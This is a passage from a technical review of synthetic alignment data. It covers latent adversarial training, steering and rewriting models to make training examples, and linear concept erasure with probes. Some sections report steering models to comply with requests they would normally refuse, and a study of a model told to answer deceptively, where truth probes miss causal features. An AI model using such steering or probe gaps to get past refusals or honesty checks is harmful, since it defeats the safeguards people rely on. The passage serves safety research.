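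The size of these effects depends heavily on the training recipe. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3's average on three tests, including the same set of mathematics problems, fell by only two points. According to Merzouk and colleagues, standard LAT uses about 5,000 harmful prompts but needs ordinary training on some 165,000 harmless ones to repair the damage. The table also can't separate the effect of wrong inherited targets from other effects of training, because a model taught to refuse thousands of requests may refuse too much even if every refusal it learned was right.

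Some newer versions cause fewer refusals of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues learn many disturbances at once to push the model's later activations in different directions, without specifying a harmful answer. They also apply the disturbances to harmless prompts and train the model to respond as it did originally. After this training, Llama 3 refused 19.5% of the harmless requests and Qwen2.5 refused 12.5%. Both rates are about half those for targeted LAT but about twice those before training. This method also relies on labels, because it requires knowing which prompts are harmless.

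Merzouk and colleagues apply LAT without harmful prompts. They train the model to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while perturbing its hidden states. Their Qwen3 model refused 66% of the harmless requests, compared with 99% after standard LAT. The reduction was smaller in the earlier paper by Le and colleagues, where Llama 3 refused 97.3% after a similar treatment and 99.6% after standard LAT.

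In a control experiment relevant to inherited labels, Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the targets, so the model learned to agree or disagree with statements at random. Harmful requests still became much less likely to succeed after enough training, but the model's score on a general knowledge test collapsed. A developer who measured only the rate of successful attacks would have concluded that the shuffled targets were fine.

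Training on disturbed hidden states also leaves gaps between the examples. Hu and colleagues used a language model to work backwards from harmful answers to prompts likely to produce them. These prompts succeeded on 98% of the harmful behaviours they tried with the original Llama 3 and on 94% after LAT, even though LAT had almost eliminated some other attacks. When they added generated prompts of this kind to the training set and disturbed their hidden states too, the figure fell to 32%. They attribute this to disturbances, however thorough, covering only the neighbourhood of each training example and missing the kinds of prompt that the training set lacks. The same should hold for LENS. If none of the 1,000 original pairs contrasts a hedged diagnosis with an overconfident one, adding noise to their codes is unlikely to produce such a pair, and no label in the dataset would mark it correctly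 if it did.

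## Training data made by steering or rewriting text

Developers can also make alignment data by steering a language model while it writes an answer, or by having a model rewrite an existing answer. Unlike LENS, both methods produce ordinary text, so anyone can read a new example and correct a wrong label. In practice, developers make thousands of examples and read only a small sample, so how often each method goes wrong still matters.

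### Steering a model to misbehave

Many developers protect chatbots with detectors, which are classifiers that flag bad answers. Detectors need examples of bad answers to learn from, but well-trained chatbots seldom write any. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can produce such examples. They steered two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, toward unfaithfulness (claims that a supplied document does not support), toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy.

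For each of these, they computed steering vectors from 128 pairs of bad and acceptable examples. They used four methods: a difference of means, the same vector scaled to length 1, and two that train a predictor and take a direction from it. They paired the examples at random, so differences in topic between the bad and acceptable ones cancel only approximately.

The main experiment used the smaller model, which had generally given better steered answers:

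1. Steer the model while it answers every prompt in a training set.
2. Put the steered answers in place of the dataset's own bad answers, and keep its acceptable ones.
3. Train a detector, based on Mistral 7B, to tell the two groups apart.
4. Test the detector on real answers that nobody steered, using the dataset's own labels.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random bad answer above a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5. One comparison detector was trained on the original bad answers, and the other on bad answers that a model was prompted to write. Each kind of bad answer had 28 steered settings (four methods, each at seven strengths).

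| Kind of bad answer | Original answers | Prompted answers | Best steered setting | Steered settings that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 |

The researchers also tried 24 settings that steered a single layer toward unfaithfulness, and report that 12 of them beat prompting. That makes 41 successes in 136 settings. (Their detailed results seem to show 11 successes among the 24, which would make it 40.)

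The best steering setting beat prompting on three of the four kinds, but this compares the best of 28 attempts with a single attempt. A developer would have to choose a setting before seeing the test results. The setting with the highest validation score gets 0.988 for hallucination, just below prompting, so steering is then ahead on two kinds.

### Stronger steering, worse detectors

A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how strongly the steered answers showed the intended fault. Answers with higher ratings tended to be worse training data for the detector. The correlation between these ratings and the detector's AUROC was −0.41 for sycophancy, −0.57 for unfaithfulness, −0.77 for hallucination and −0.79 for toxicity. With the plain difference of means, for example, raising the steering strength from 0.4 to 0.7 cut the hallucination detector's AUROC from 0.988 to 0.653.

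This is probably partly because strong steering damages the text. More coherent answers went with better detectors for three of the four faults, but the relationship was reversed for sycophancy. Stronger steering also made answers less diverse in seven of eight combinations of model and fault, as measured by compressing whole sets of answers, since repetitive text compresses further. It mostly made the smaller model's answers shorter and the larger model's longer.

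Because of this kind of drift, the detector can lower its training loss by learning to recognise steered text rather than bad answers, since every bad answer in its training set comes from a steered model and every acceptable one comes from the original dataset. Recognising steered text doesn't help on the test, where none of the answers were steered.

Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, which is low whenever any one of the three is low. With their best measure of diversity, the harmonic mean had a correlation with AUROC of between 0.27 and 0.43 for all four kinds. This is better than using success alone, but a correlation of 0.27 over 28 settings is weak evidence.

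### Labels by construction

Labelling a steered answer relies on an assumption similar to the one behind an inherited label, except that the developer wants the value-relevant attribute to change and assumes that it did. Deshpande and colleagues labelled every steered training answer as bad because they had steered it. They used the judge model to rate only answers to 100 validation prompts per setting, so it did not remove failures from the training set. Whenever steering had no effect, an acceptable answer entered the data as an example of toxicity or sycophancy.

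This probably happened most often with toxicity, where the judge's ratings hardly rose as steering strength increased. The share of wrong labels is unknown for all four kinds. The test labels are more trustworthy because they come from the original datasets, although the toxicity labels were made only by applying a cut-off to a numerical score.

The researchers replaced the original bad answers with steered ones because adding steered answers to the originals hid the effects of poor steering. When they added them, nearly all the detectors performed similarly to the one trained on original data, even with poor steering settings, because the original examples let the detectors tolerate the noisy ones. A developer who added steered answers to a good dataset in this common way would have seen no sign that the steering was poor.

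### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Rewriting starts from an existing answer, so a developer can ask for one change and compare the two versions. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use this to train reward models. They want to stop reward models from scoring answers by features such as length and formatting, which often accompany good answers without making them good. Their method, CROME, needs no list of these misleading features. It works as follows:

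1. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) reads a question with its preferred and rejected answers. It names five attributes that quality should depend on, and lists what would raise or lower each.
2. For each attribute, it rewrites the preferred answer to be worse in that respect and the rejected answer to be better, with instructions to leave everything else alone.
3. A further prompt asks a model whether only the intended attribute changed. Rewrites that fail this check are dropped.
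4. The original preferred answer gets the label "better" against its degraded versions, and each improved version gets it against the original rejected answer.
5. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, are attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties.

For a tie, the training loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

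In one example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Both answers list greenhouse gases and changes in land use. The preferred answer explains that the gases trap heat, while the rejected one leaves this out and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that does not exist. The model's list of attributes that matter consists of accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

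The rewrite that degrades accuracy changes the explanation so that the gases "make the sky brighter", and adds that global warming has one major cause. This pair is useful for training the reward model because the false answer has almost the same length and layout as the true one.

The other rewrites are less clean. The version with degraded clarity deletes the statement that the gases trap heat, which also makes the answer less complete. The version with degraded conciseness adds padding, as intended, but some of the padding is wrong. It adds the claim that sunlight reflected from cleared land causes warming, which contradicts the original's statement that cleared land reflects less sunlight. The original statement is also mistaken, since cleared land usually reflects more sunlight than forest. Both rewrites passed the check. Only one of the ten rewrites in this example failed, an attempt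 to make the rejected answer more concise.

The preference labels are still correct, because the original answer is better than each of its degraded versions. But the label "differs only in conciseness" would mislead anyone who reused the padded answer with it.

### What CROME gains

The table gives results for reward models based on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly. RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first, and reWordBench repeats the test after changes such as paraphrases, typos and irrelevant additions. RRM is an earlier method that augments the training data with answers to other questions.

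| Training data | RewardBench average | Safety part | Reasoning part | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |
| CROME, rewrites by Gemma 3 27B | 85.2% | 83.5% | 91.1% | 67.9% |

The last row suggests that CROME does not depend entirely on a strong model to write the answers, though a strong one helps. CROME beat RRM on safety in all six combinations of base model and reward model type, by 6.5 to 12.4 percentage points. It did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat questions in five of the six and on hard chat questions in three. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, it was no better than training without augmentation (74.0% against 74.6%), so the benefit appears when the test data differ from the training data.

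Srivastava and colleagues also varied the tie pairs, and every version with ties beat the version without them. Attaching answers to unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. For the version that did best on reWordBench, they rewrote the rejected answer until its content matched the preferred one and labeled the result a tie. They also tried plain paraphrases as ties, but warn that a paraphrase can alter the content by accident, which would make the tie label wrong.

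### Features that move along with the attribute

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a rewrite may change more than it should. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and they say features like length are very hard to separate from the attribute being changed. Their theoretical guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that changing a relevant attribute leaves every misleading feature unchanged.

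The tie pairs are meant to keep the reward model from learning to reward a rewrite's unintended changes. If the clearer rewrite is also longer, for example, the preference pair rewards both clarity and length. A tie pair attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question, such as one about train times. Neither answer is useful there, so the tie label trains the reward model not to score the longer one higher. This requires no further rewriting, so it introduces no new unintended changes.

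It does assume that what the reward model learns from useless answers carries over to useful ones. A reward model could instead compute

score = relevance × (quality + length).

For an unrelated question, relevance is zero, so both answers score zero and satisfy the tie, but the preference for length is unchanged for relevant questions. The improvement from adding ties suggests that real reward models do not learn only this behavior, but it does not show how much of the preference for length remains.

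A more basic problem for honesty and harmfulness is that an irrelevant answer can still be false or harmful. If a user asks about train times, a polite paragraph about the climate and an insult are both useless, but the insult is worse. The claim that greenhouse gases brighten the sky is false whatever the question was. Labelling such pairs as ties trains the reward model to ignore harm and falsehood in irrelevant answers. CROME's safety scores rose anyway, so any damage was smaller than the benefit on that test. A developer could avoid the problem by using only pairs of answers that are equally honest and harmless, but would have to check them first.

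CROME's last filter may also raise the share of wrong labels. It keeps a new pair only if a reward model trained on the original data predicts the pair's label with low confidence or predicts a different one. This removes easy examples, but a good reward model will also predict a different label when the given one is wrong, so the filter tends to keep mislabeled pairs. CROME generates about eleven times as much data as the original set and ends with roughly two and a half times as much, so it discards more than three quarters of what it generates. If 2% of the generated labels were wrong and all of those pairs survived, about 9% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

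### How often rewrites change something else

*UNMASK* (2026) measured rewriting errors directly. A human reviewer checked 100 edits in which a language model had removed one feature from a text and a judge model had approved the result. The model had removed the right feature in 98 of the edits, and the text's original label was still correct in 94. The label was still correct for 49 of 50 online comments labelled for toxicity, but for only 45 of 50 sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. In the other five pairs, subtle shifts in meaning had left the two sentences neither implying nor contradicting each other.

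In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), GPT-4.1 paraphrased 400 chatbot answers using as few of the original words as possible. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and accepted 39. The other one answered a question with a single correct answer, such as the name of a particular country, so rewording made it wrong. A judge model flagged 9 of the 400, or 2.25%.

These figures, between 2% and 6%, are far lower than the 24% to 38% of radiology paraphrases in which Belem and colleagues found a changed degree of certainty. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the question the checkers asked probably matters more. A reader who asks whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning may accept "pneumonia" as a paraphrase of "possible pneumonia", whereas Belem and colleagues compared certainty specifically. Radiology reports also contain many hedges that a paraphrase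 can drop. A low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that rewriting preserves honesty. The samples are also small, and one failure in 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%.

Fixed rules can be more reliable than free rewriting. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses rules that each delete one habit from an answer and keep the remaining text word for word. After the researchers refined the rules on samples, the one for concluding summaries removed no final answer in 10,907 rewrites. The rule for disclaimers was less precise, since about one in eight of the sentences it deleted was not a disclaimer. Deleting a real disclaimer may also make an answer less honest.

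Automatic checks can catch some errors. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects a rewritten answer if it shares too few words with the original or, in fields such as mathematics and code, if any number is missing. The number check would catch a change from 500 mg to 5,000 mg if it were applied to the earlier headache answer. Neither check would detect the loss of "probably", because removing it keeps all the numbers and nearly all the words.

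Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit short biographies to change the person's gender and nothing else, so that a classifier can't use gender to guess the person's occupation. Claude Opus makes each edit, and Claude Sonnet judges it. An edit that fails is corrected once and judged again. The researchers also run five automatic checks, including one on length, and discard any edit that fails one.

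The mathematics data didn't require free rewriting because the misleading feature was a separate sentence in which a user gives an opinion about whether a solution is correct. Replacing that sentence doesn't change the solution, so its correctness label is certain to remain right. The same method would work for other features that can be confined to their own sentence, such as a greeting, but tone and confidence usually can't be.

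### Rewriting twice

Some unintended changes are consistent enough for a developer to cancel out. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how much a given attribute affects a reward model's score. They found that GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change something else, and reward models prefer text without errors.

In one test, GPT-4o rewrote film reviews that began with a vowel so that they began with a consonant, which should not change the score. The score of one review full of typing errors rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the first letter had no effect, since both have corrected spelling.

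This works on average if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the intended change. Hedging may well break the first condition, because a model may remove hedges when asked to make an answer warmer and add them when asked to make it colder.

*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that every edit makes incidental changes along with the intended one. Changing only the patient's gender in medical exam questions altered a model's answers in 14.9% of cases. According to the paper, such a figure means little unless it is compared with how often a paraphrase of similar size alters the answers.

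Rewriting twice can also produce cleaner training pairs, because both texts in a pair share the rewriter's habits. However, the labels they inherit from the original can still be wrong. If both rewrites have lost the same hedge, the comparison between them is fair, but the original's label of "honest" no longer applies to either.

### Noise, steering and rewriting compared

The table lists these methods alongside LENS. The flip rates come from different tasks and judges, so they don't show which method makes fewer mistakes.

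| | Latent noise (LENS) | Steering | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 12 minutes of computing in the main experiment | One generated answer per example, plus a search for a good setting | One or more model calls per example |
| Access needed | The model's embeddings | The model's activations while it writes | Any capable language model |
| Can a person read the result? | No | Yes | Yes |
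| Known flip rate | About 6% of preference pairs, as scored by a reward model | Not measured for the training answers | About 2% to 6% in general checks, but 24% to 38% for certainty in radiology sentences |

Rewriting text costs more than adding noise, but it is still affordable. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or roughly an eighth of a cent per rewrite. Methods that check and revise their rewrites cost more. *iFlip* (2026), which gives the rewriting model repeated feedback, raised the success rate of edits meant to change a label by 78.8% on average, with only a small loss of similarity to the original text. It also took much longer to run.

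Steering looks hardest to justify when the developer only wants to vary an existing answer. It needs access to the model's internals, most steering settings did worse than a plain prompt, and the model writes a new answer in which anything may differ from the original. But steering can produce behaviour that a model would refuse to show on request.

The main benefit of readable text is that a judge can check each example and reject the bad ones. But *UNMASK* still had a 6% error rate after a judge model had approved every edit, so a second check by a similar model may find few of the remaining errors.

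## Using labels to keep a move away from honesty, harm and correctness

A developer with a few hundred labelled answers can try to make latent moves safer by training probes for honesty, harmfulness and correctness, then allowing only moves that leave all three readings unchanged. This requires little labelling, because one set of labels can constrain any number of moves. Whether it protects the inherited labels depends on how closely each probe's reading follows the attribute.

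### Removing the probes' directions from a move

Suppose an honesty probe reads w·h from an activation h, and the developer plans a move v. The repair subtracts the part of v that lies along w:

v′ = v − (w·v / w·w) w.

Now w·v′ = 0, so the reading stays the same however large the step. (Image researchers used the same subtraction to age a face without changing its gender.) For several probes, the developer stacks them as the rows of a matrix W:

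v′ = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W v.

The inverse corrects for overlap between the probes. For example, if the honesty probe is (1, 0, 0), the correctness probe is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the move is (1, 1, 1), subtracting the honesty part gives (0, 1, 1). Then subtracting the correctness part gives (−0.48, 0.36, 1), which changes the honesty reading again. The matrix formula gives (0, 0, 1), which changes neither reading. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, three probes still leave 4,093 dimensions for the move.

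### Linear concept erasure

Researchers in fairness and privacy developed this kind of projection to delete an attribute, such as gender, from a representation. An augmenter wants to keep honesty in the vector and delete it only from the move. Both uses require knowing which directions carry the attribute.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
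2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space, the set of directions that don't affect its output.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until none beats guessing.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each partly predict the attribute. But many rounds delete a lot of other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' means, removed gender information about as well as repeated projection and changed the rest of the space less.

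A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can work. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. A linear classifier's average output for a class depends only on the class's mean, so if the means are equal, its outputs differ between classes only in how they scatter, and under any convex loss scatter never helps. LEACE equalises the means with the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors. For a yes-no attribute, its formula reduces to

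r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·Δ] Δ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δ,

where μ is the average activation, Δ the difference between the two class means and Σ the covariance matrix. In words, it reads the attribute with the probe w and then subtracts the right amount of Δ.

To remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of that information readable, while LEACE deleted 17. Using LEACE to remove gender from short biographies lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's occupation only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

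By the formula, if a probe-constrained move v satisfies w·v = 0, then r(h + v) = r(h) + v, so the move changes only the part of the vector that erasure would leave behind. A "safe" move could therefore change any information about honesty that survives LEACE.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds the condition that the edit must not change the vectors' covariance with a second labelled property. A developer could then remove honesty from a set of vectors while keeping tone, but would need labels for both. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a steering vector's component from an activation is the special case of LEACE in which activations average zero and vary equally in all directions. Real activations meet neither condition, so plain deletion generally changes them more than necessary.

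### Correlated attributes

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe for a concept can also rely on features of the main task, even in very favourable conditions. They assume that the concept and the main task have separate coordinates, and that the concept's coordinates alone predict it perfectly. A probe trained to maximise its margin (the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples) will still put some weight on the task coordinates if these help to separate the hardest examples, because this widens the margin even though it doesn't improve accuracy.

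Projecting out such a tilted probe mixes the two properties. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts profession without using gender. After one round of INLP, its input mixes profession with gender, and the classifier becomes unfair. Further rounds can't undo the damage, and enough of them can shrink the vector to zero. On four datasets, the more strongly the concept and task were correlated, the more task information INLP removed, until the task classifier was guessing at random.

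LEACE doesn't need repeated rounds, but correlation affects it too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,237 chest X-rays in which doctors had marked collapsed lungs and chest tubes. Of the images with a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers used LEACE to remove information about the tube from a medical image model's vectors. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and TC-LEACE is the researchers' own variant.

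| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung with a linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, a classifier given the diagnosis could still detect the tube fairly well. A linear probe for the tube missed this remaining information, scoring exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires. LEACE also badly damaged the information about lungs.

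This happens because the average difference between images with and without a tube is partly a difference in lungs. To equalise the overall means, LEACE has to offset the lung difference with an opposite shift between tube and no-tube images that share a diagnosis. As He and colleagues prove, when two yes-no labels such as tube and diagnosis are associated, no edit can equalise the means both overall and within each diagnosis without also destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis.

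TC-LEACE equalises the means only within each diagnosis. The equivalent for alignment data would be to compare honest with dishonest answers among the correct ones, do the same among the incorrect ones, and add both resulting directions to W. Every example would need a label for both attributes, and the dataset would need enough examples of all four combinations. The rarest combination in the X-ray data had only about 100 training examples for a vector of 768 numbers, which made its direction imprecise.

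### Information that linear probes cannot read

An attribute can survive erasure if the model encodes it along a curve or in a combination of features. He and colleagues also applied LEACE to 85 pairs of face attributes in four image models. On new images, linear classifiers then recovered the erased attribute with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. Constrained moves act on exactly what erasure leaves behind, so they could change a good deal that a linear honesty probe would not detect. These results on face attributes don't show how much honesty a language model encodes in this way.

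*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier in INLP with a neural network and uses its gradient to choose the direction to remove, so the direction differs from one example to the next. An augmenter could similarly reject any move that changes a nonlinear probe's output. This would catch more than a linear probe does, but *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can stop every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept without damaging the rest of the vector, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

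### When the model uses a different direction

Even if honesty is a single linear direction, the probe has to find it quite precisely. Let u be the direction the model really uses and w the probe's direction, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Most researchers would be pleased with such a probe. We can write

u = 0.9w + 0.44p,

where p has length 1 and is at right angles to w, because √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. A unit move along p leaves the probe's reading unchanged and travels 0.44 along the direction the model uses. With a cosine similarity of 0.99, the figure is still 0.14.

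This is the worst case, and random noise would usually cause much less movement along u. But a tone vector isn't random, and the correlation that contaminates it can also tilt the probe.

The tone vector a + 0.6b adds 0.6 units of honesty (b) for each unit of warmth (a). If warm answers in the probe's training data also tend to be honest, the result of Kumar and colleagues suggests that an honesty probe may put some weight on warmth. If the probe is w = 0.9b + 0.44a, projecting the tone vector away from it leaves a multiple of 0.9a − 0.44b. Each unit of warmth now lowers honesty by 0.48 units. The side effect has changed sign and is nearly as large as before, but the probe shows no change. With honesty scored as before, making answers one unit warmer would make the inherited label wrong for 19% of all answers, or 37% of the honest ones.

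It is hard to measure how far real probes are from the directions that models use, but several studies find a gap. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from a probe adjusted for covariance, much like the w in LEACE, to the plain difference of means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with about 9 to 12 billion parameters, and adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and attribute, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. A direction can steer well for reasons other than matching u, so this result doesn't give the cosine similarity in the example, but it does show that the best direction for reading an attribute may not be the best one for changing it.

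In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined a truth probe for the model. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by their weight in the probe and again by their influence on the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

They then deleted small groups of features. Deleting features from both lists reversed 13% to 27% of the answers but shifted the probe's reading by only 5%. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe shifted its reading by 24% and reversed 6% of the answers. A small change in the reading was therefore no sign of a small change in behaviour. (Nearly all the reversals the researchers broke down went from "true" to "false", so deleting the features biased the answers and did not make the model honest.)

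*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) partly remedies this by restricting a probe to directions that strongly affect later layers, which made steering much better and detection only slightly worse. Another easy check is to compare probes with one another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probes for each of three concepts: deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. Low similarity between two probes for the same concept suggests that at least one is wrong, but high similarity may only mean that they learned the same confound.

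### Correctness and other attributes without one direction

Whether an answer is correct depends on the question. Suppose the correct answer to one question is 5% and to another is 20%, and a dataset pairs each question with each answer, so half the pairs are correct. If the model represents question and answer in separate coordinates, the correct and incorrect pairs have the same average vector, because each set contains both questions and both answers once. The LEACE theorem then implies that no linear probe can separate them. A projection based on such a probe would permit every move, including one that swaps the answers.

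A model may also compute whether an answer fits its question and store the result in a form a probe can read. *ChainSearch* (2026) found that a linear probe could predict well above chance, early in a model's reasoning on a synthetic search task, whether the final answer would be right. But the model derives this stored result from the question and the answer. If a developer holds the result fixed and moves other coordinates so that 500 mg becomes 5,000 mg, the vector combines a dangerous dose with an internal mark of "correct". The probe cannot detect the error because the developer kept its reading from changing.

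Steering experiments also suggest that correctness directions are not simple controls. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that signals of correctness were readable in models answering medical questions, but steering with a fixed vector did not fix the errors. Erasing the direction with LEACE lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, which the paper takes as a sign that the direction is entangled with the computation of the answer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe separated true from false perfectly, yet small steering moves along its direction had no consistent effect. (In that test the model never answered truthfully to begin with, so only an improvement could have shown up.)

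Harmfulness has the opposite problem, because different kinds of harm may need different directions. W has room for hundreds of rows, so the developer can add a probe for each kind, but each probe needs its own labels. No row protects an attribute that nobody labeled, which may include hedging if it is only loosely related to the honesty labels.

### Methods that reduce the side effects of steering

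Some recent methods limit side effects without a probe for every attribute. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, published one in May. Their method, COAST, starts from an activation h and a target direction d, both of length 1, and looks for the new activation x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

subject to x also having length 1 and d·x equalling a chosen value. Here Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, so a change costs more in directions where activations are usually large. If activations are typically ten times as large along one direction as along another, the same step costs a hundred times as much.

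COAST needs examples of the target behaviour to find d, but no labels for anything it protects. The researchers steered four models to comply with requests they would normally refuse, and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At equal steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than adding a vector. Most of this gain seems to come from preserving the activation's length, because a plain rotation toward d did almost as well. On Llama 3.1 8B, COAST had an average accuracy of 65.7% and a steering success rate of 52.1%, compared with 65.95% and 51.7% for rotation.

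The benchmarks covered reasoning, knowledge and common misconceptions, but not honesty or the harmfulness of ordinary answers. A low penalty in COAST's formula also doesn't guarantee safety. If honesty accounts for little of the variation in general text, COAST penalizes changes to it only lightly and may push the side effects there. A developer could fix this by giving an honesty feature extra weight, which the framework allows, but finding that feature still requires labels.

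*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) reports that some earlier vectors for models that describe images reduced hallucination partly by making captions shorter. Those vectors came from comparing activations for an intact image and a randomly disturbed one, and random disturbance affects more than hallucination. The paper's method, MESA, addresses this side effect.

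MESA instead trains a small network to disturb the image's representation. One term in its loss pulls the model's predicted words toward those it gives for blurred, masked or scrambled images. The other term keeps the probabilities of less likely words close to their original values. The steering vector comes from the difference between the original and disturbed activations. All the supervision comes from the model's own outputs, so MESA needs no human labels.

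On 1,000 photographs, MESA lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object from 48.8% to 31.0%, while average length fell only from 98.7 to 93.5. VTI, an earlier steering method, lowered the share to 40.7% and shortened captions to 80.3. MESA's captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present (75.8%, down from 77.7%). The tests covered hallucination, length and word choice. MESA works because its designers knew which side effects they wanted to prevent and could get a training signal for them from damaged images. Honesty has no obvious equivalent, because it would require altering a question in a way that makes the model less honest and changes nothing else.

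The April method closest to the needs of alignment data steers toward honesty itself. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each prompt has two versions that differ only in a closing instruction to tell the truth or to deflect. The researchers trained a probe on the model's own responses to both versions. The labels come from the instructions, so they take little work to produce.

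While the steered model writes, the probe takes a reading ρ from each token's activation. If ρ is above a threshold m, the method does nothing. If ρ is below m, one version of the method moves it to a typical honest value. The other reflects it across the threshold to 2m − ρ, so a reading slightly below m changes only slightly.

In Llama 3.3 70B, these versions raised the score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%. Both caused less repetition in long conversations than adding the same vector to every token. The researchers also tested steering toward compassion and measured coherence and general ability, but they did not measure harmfulness separately. The reflecting version preserved general ability best. The other version damaged general ability when steering Llama toward honesty, because many tokens in neutral text fell below the threshold. A boundary learned from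 models covering up mistakes evidently didn't suit text where honesty was not at issue.

A developer could use this as a repair step after the tone move, restoring the honesty reading if it has dropped below the threshold. But the repair uses the same probe as the projection, so it would have the same errors. If the tone move had removed "probably" from a sentence, restoring the reading would not put the word back unless the model rewrote the sentence.

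### Fixing a concept's location during training

All these methods search a finished model for directions. A developer who trains the model could instead decide in advance where a concept should go, by adding a term for labelled examples to the training loss:

task loss + λ(u·h − y)²,

where u is a direction the developer has chosen, y the label and λ the weight of the term. The hope is that related concepts will settle around these anchors, so that the developer knows where to find them. Early work on this idea has used colours, which have known factors and are easy to plot, so it provides no evidence yet about honesty. The method needs labels for every concept it anchors, though not necessarily on every example.

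The extra term puts honesty into u but doesn't keep it out of the other coordinates. The model may store a second copy there, and a move that leaves u alone could change that copy. Inherited labels depend on keeping honesty out of the other coordinates, which corresponds to the consistency that Shu and colleagues could guarantee only under idealised conditions.

One could also train the model against a second classifier that reads the remaining coordinates, as Jacobsen and colleagues proposed for images. Kumar and colleagues show that this can fail too. In their example, an encoder compresses profession and gender into one number. Two encodings both predict profession perfectly and reduce the gender classifier to guessing, but training prefers the one with the wider margin on profession, which still contains some gender information. *LEACE* suggests building erasure into training to constrain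 what a model learns, but notes that the optimiser might get around the constraint by encoding the attribute nonlinearly, where the linear check can't detect it.

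## How to test a move before trusting its labels

A developer who uses probes to constrain a move can't use the same probes to check it, because the constraint fixes their readings in advance. Someone has to look at the altered examples. A sample will do if it is large enough and the judges can recognise when a label has flipped.

### The procedure

For a move meant to change only an answer's tone, the test could go as follows:

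1. Fix the direction and step size, and decide how high a flip rate is acceptable for honesty, for harmfulness and for correctness.
2. Draw labelled answers at random and apply the move once to each.
3. Turn the moved vectors into text, either with a decoder or by having the language model write from them.
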